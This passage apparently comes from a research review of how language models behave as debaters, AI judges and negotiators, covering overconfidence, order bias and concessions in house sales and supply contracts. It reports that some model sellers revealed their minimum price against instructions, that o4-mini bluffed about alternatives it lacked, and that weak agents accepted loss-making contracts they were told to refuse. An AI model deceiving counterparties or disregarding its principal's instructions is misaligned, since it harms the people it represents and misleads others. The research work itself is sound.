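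Overconfidence could do the models little harm, because the judges never saw their estimates and the models had no decisions to base on them. It would matter if the models could settle. For example, two litigants who each put their chance of winning at 83% would go to court unless their combined legal costs were at least two thirds of the sum at stake.

The debaters were models available between February and May 2025, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with models from 2026. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) provides newer evidence from models that debate to solve a problem together. In the most extreme case, the model Ministral reported an average confidence of 98.1% on a set of hard arithmetic problems and got 14.4% of them right. Confidence was also a worse guide to which answers were correct when models debated than when each revised its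 answer alone. These models had no opponent to beat, so the study does not show whether newer models still overrate their chances in a contest.

### How AI audiences respond to confidence

An overconfident debater could gain if its audience treated confidence as a sign of being right. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), two models debated questions about cause and effect, and each was more likely to change its answer when the other was more confident. The researchers couldn't tell whether the more confident model had made better arguments or whether the confidence score it stated was itself persuasive. *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* (2025) likewise suggests that when models disagree, the final answer depends heavily on which of them states the higher confidence.

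If models defer to confidence, an overconfident model will get its way more often, and the user will get more wrong answers. But the advantage disappears when every model claims to be certain. In *The Cost of Consensus*, between 78.5% and 95.6% of confidence scores, depending on the model, were the maximum of 100, so the scores could hardly help settle a disagreement.

A model that is highly confident in a wrong answer can still be corrected. *CRAwDAD* reports 577 cases in which the first speaker was more than 90% confident in a wrong answer and changed it after the debate.

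*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* (2025) found that models argued more persuasively for positions that matched what they already believed. This resembles the slightly higher marks judges gave human debaters who believed their own side. But the finding concerns belief in a position rather than in one's own skill, and a model may simply have better arguments for a position it considers likely.

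AI judges can also respond strongly to factors unrelated to either debater. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) had judges decide which of two statements was correct and presented every debate in both orders. The table shows the results for judges that had mostly been right before the debate.

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right when the correct side came first | Right when it came second |
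|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 81.5% | 89.6% | 58.6% |
| Llama | 81.0% | 86.5% | 53.5% |
| Gemma | 77.0% | 94.8% | 29.3% |

With judges like these, a debater might gain more from speaking first than from sounding confident. Gemma's confidence in its verdicts stayed above 93% in every condition, even when most of them were wrong. The title indicates that people did better as judges. Because these experiments used AI audiences, they can't show whether people reward an AI debater for confident wording.

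### Sellers that give the money away

Overconfidence should lead a negotiator to ask for too much, but most of the evidence shows models conceding too much.

In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had four small OpenAI models negotiate over a house with an asking price of $240,000. The seller could accept as little as $225,000 and the buyer could pay up to $235,000, but neither knew the other's limit. Each model played both roles in 100 negotiations. The table compares the models' median prices with those of people who negotiated over the same house in an earlier study.

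| Negotiators | Median price | Seller's share of the $10,000 between the limits |
|---|---|---|
| People | $230,000 | 50% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $228,500 | 35% |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | 13% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | $225,000 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | 0% |

The buyers' offers centred on $225,000, the lowest price the seller could accept. Sellers often revealed that figure early in the conversation, although they were instructed not to. A seller with a higher opinion of the house, or of its own position, would probably have done better.

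The models also took little account of how strong their position was. Shah and colleagues varied how good an alternative each side had and how soon it needed a deal. When the models also had details of the house and its neighbourhood, o4-mini's buyers paid a median of $235,000, their limit, when in a strong position and $233,800 when in a weak one. Weak sellers still opened with very high demands, as if they overrated their position, but strong buyers behaved as if they underrated theirs. Fixed habits explain both patterns better than a general belief in their own worth does.

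Some models bluffed about alternatives they did not have. In the original house sale, o4-mini did this in 7% of negotiations, compared with 3% for people.

In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) also found models too ready to concede. Three players traded coloured chips that each valued differently. If one player values a blue chip at $0.20 and another at $0.90, a trade can make both better off. When language models played each other, they made modest proposals and usually accepted them. People playing each other made offers closer to an even split and rejected more of them. In the version with three colours, the best-performing models achieved 62% of the possible gains and people 59%. A simple program achieved up to 80% by estimating the other players' values and proposing the trade it expected to earn the most from, even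 though the others often turned it down.

An aggressive proposal carries little risk in this game, since a player whose proposal is refused can propose again on a later turn. Each group also contained only one kind of player, so the results don't show how much an aggressive program would take from a language model that concedes. The models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, date from 2024.

Better information about the other side doesn't seem to solve the problem. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) told some agents what their partner cared about. These agents understood the information early but didn't reliably get better deals, and they often gave up more than they received. The final agreement depended heavily on the opening offers. An agent that overrated its goods would presumably open with a higher demand, so it might well end up with more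 against partners like these.

### Losses in supply contracts

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, tested newer models on a harder problem and measured how much money they lost. A shop and a supplier negotiated how many units the shop would buy and the total price. Each unit cost $30 to make and sold for $60. Only the shop knew whether customers would want about 80 units or about 40. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba first negotiated with copies of themselves, 2,160 times in all.

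They reached agreement 98.9% of the time and achieved 95.4% of the possible profit. Failed negotiations cost about 1% of the possible profit, while badly chosen contract terms cost almost 3%. Both sides earned nothing if they failed to agree, which helps explain why impasse was rare. Neither side could hold out because it overrated its prospects without a deal, as a plaintiff who expects to win in court might.

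Delay had a larger nominal cost. The negotiations took about three rounds, compared with 1.25 for players who calculated perfectly, and under the models' instructions, a deal lost value with every round. With this discount, the models lost about a third of the possible profit. Liang and Xu treat this figure as a stress test, since a round takes the models only seconds. Suppliers that made the first offer typically proposed about 60 units, halfway between the two possible levels of demand, and so usually had to adjust the quantity later. The delay therefore doesn't necessarily come from asking for too much.

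Some agents agreed to contracts that lost them money, although they had been instructed to refuse. This happened in 19.2% of negotiations between the weakest models, 0.6% of those between mid-range models and none of those between the strongest. In 109 of the 138 cases that Liang and Xu classified, the shop agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn.

For example, a shop may overestimate the value of what it is buying rather than of what it has to offer. Suppose it orders 80 units to sell at $60 each, when demand averages 80 but typically varies by 10 in either direction. It will sometimes have unsold stock, so it can expect to sell only about 76 units and take in about $4,560. If it assumes it will sell all 80, it will expect $4,800. If it then agrees to pay $4,700 for the order, it loses about $140 on average.

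### What firm demands are worth

Liang and Xu then had the strongest model from each company negotiate with the other two. All 1,440 of these negotiations ended in agreement. The table shows each model's average share of the profit (the figure for Qwen as a buyer follows from the other two models' results).

| Model | Share as the shop | Share as the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67% | 48% |
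| GPT-5.2 | 55% | 43% |
| Qwen3-Max | 60% | 27% |

In its opening offers, Gemini claimed 82 to 92% of the profit. Qwen, as a supplier, usually started from its costs and added a modest margin. As a buyer, Gemini received two thirds of the profit. Demands that bring in two thirds beat an equal split as long as they cause fewer than a quarter of negotiations to fail, and here they caused none to fail.

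These results show only that bold demands carry little risk when opponents give way, not that Gemini overrated itself. Gemini's advantage largely disappeared when it faced a copy of itself, which made equally bold demands. The buyer then got 54% and the seller 46%.

A stronger model from the same company also gained by holding out. GPT-5.2 earned an average of $931 as a supplier to the weaker GPT-5-mini, which earned $680 when the roles were reversed. Deals took about 0.4 rounds longer when GPT-5.2 was the supplier.

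### Giving an agent a false view of its position

To test whether an inflated self-image helps a negotiator, researchers would have to give one to some agents and compare their results with those of other agents. *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (2025) comes fairly close by assigning buyers and sellers personalities, including a competitive one and a selfish one. The personalities changed the price, the share of negotiations that succeeded and the amount of conflict. But telling an agent to be selfish affects how it behaves without necessarily changing what it thinks its goods are worth.

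Liang and Xu came closer to this by varying how much an agent believed would be lost through delay. A negotiator who loses less by waiting has a stronger position. If a supplier's owner loses 30% of a deal's value with each round of delay but tells the agent that he loses only 10%, the agent overestimates its position. The other side reads the same figure, so the false belief can have a commitment effect.

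When delay is counted at its true cost rather than by the agent's own accounting, exaggerating the owner's patience gave the owner the highest average payoff for seven of the nine models in the supplier's role. The truth worked better for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. In the shop's role, exaggeration was best for only three models, the truth for four, and understating the owner's patience for two.

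This fits the prediction by Heifetz and colleagues that a player can gain by letting someone with different aims play for her. But she doesn't always gain, even when the other side sees the inflated belief. When the true cost of delay was 10% a round, five of the nine models earned more as the shop if their owner overstated that cost. GPT-5-mini's average payoff was $234 higher when it believed that each round would cost 30%. A buyer that thinks waiting will cost little may bargain for too long, and its owner then loses money because of the delay.

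Liang and Xu exaggerated the patience of only one side at a time. If both owners exaggerated, the advantage might disappear, as it did for Gemini against a copy of itself.
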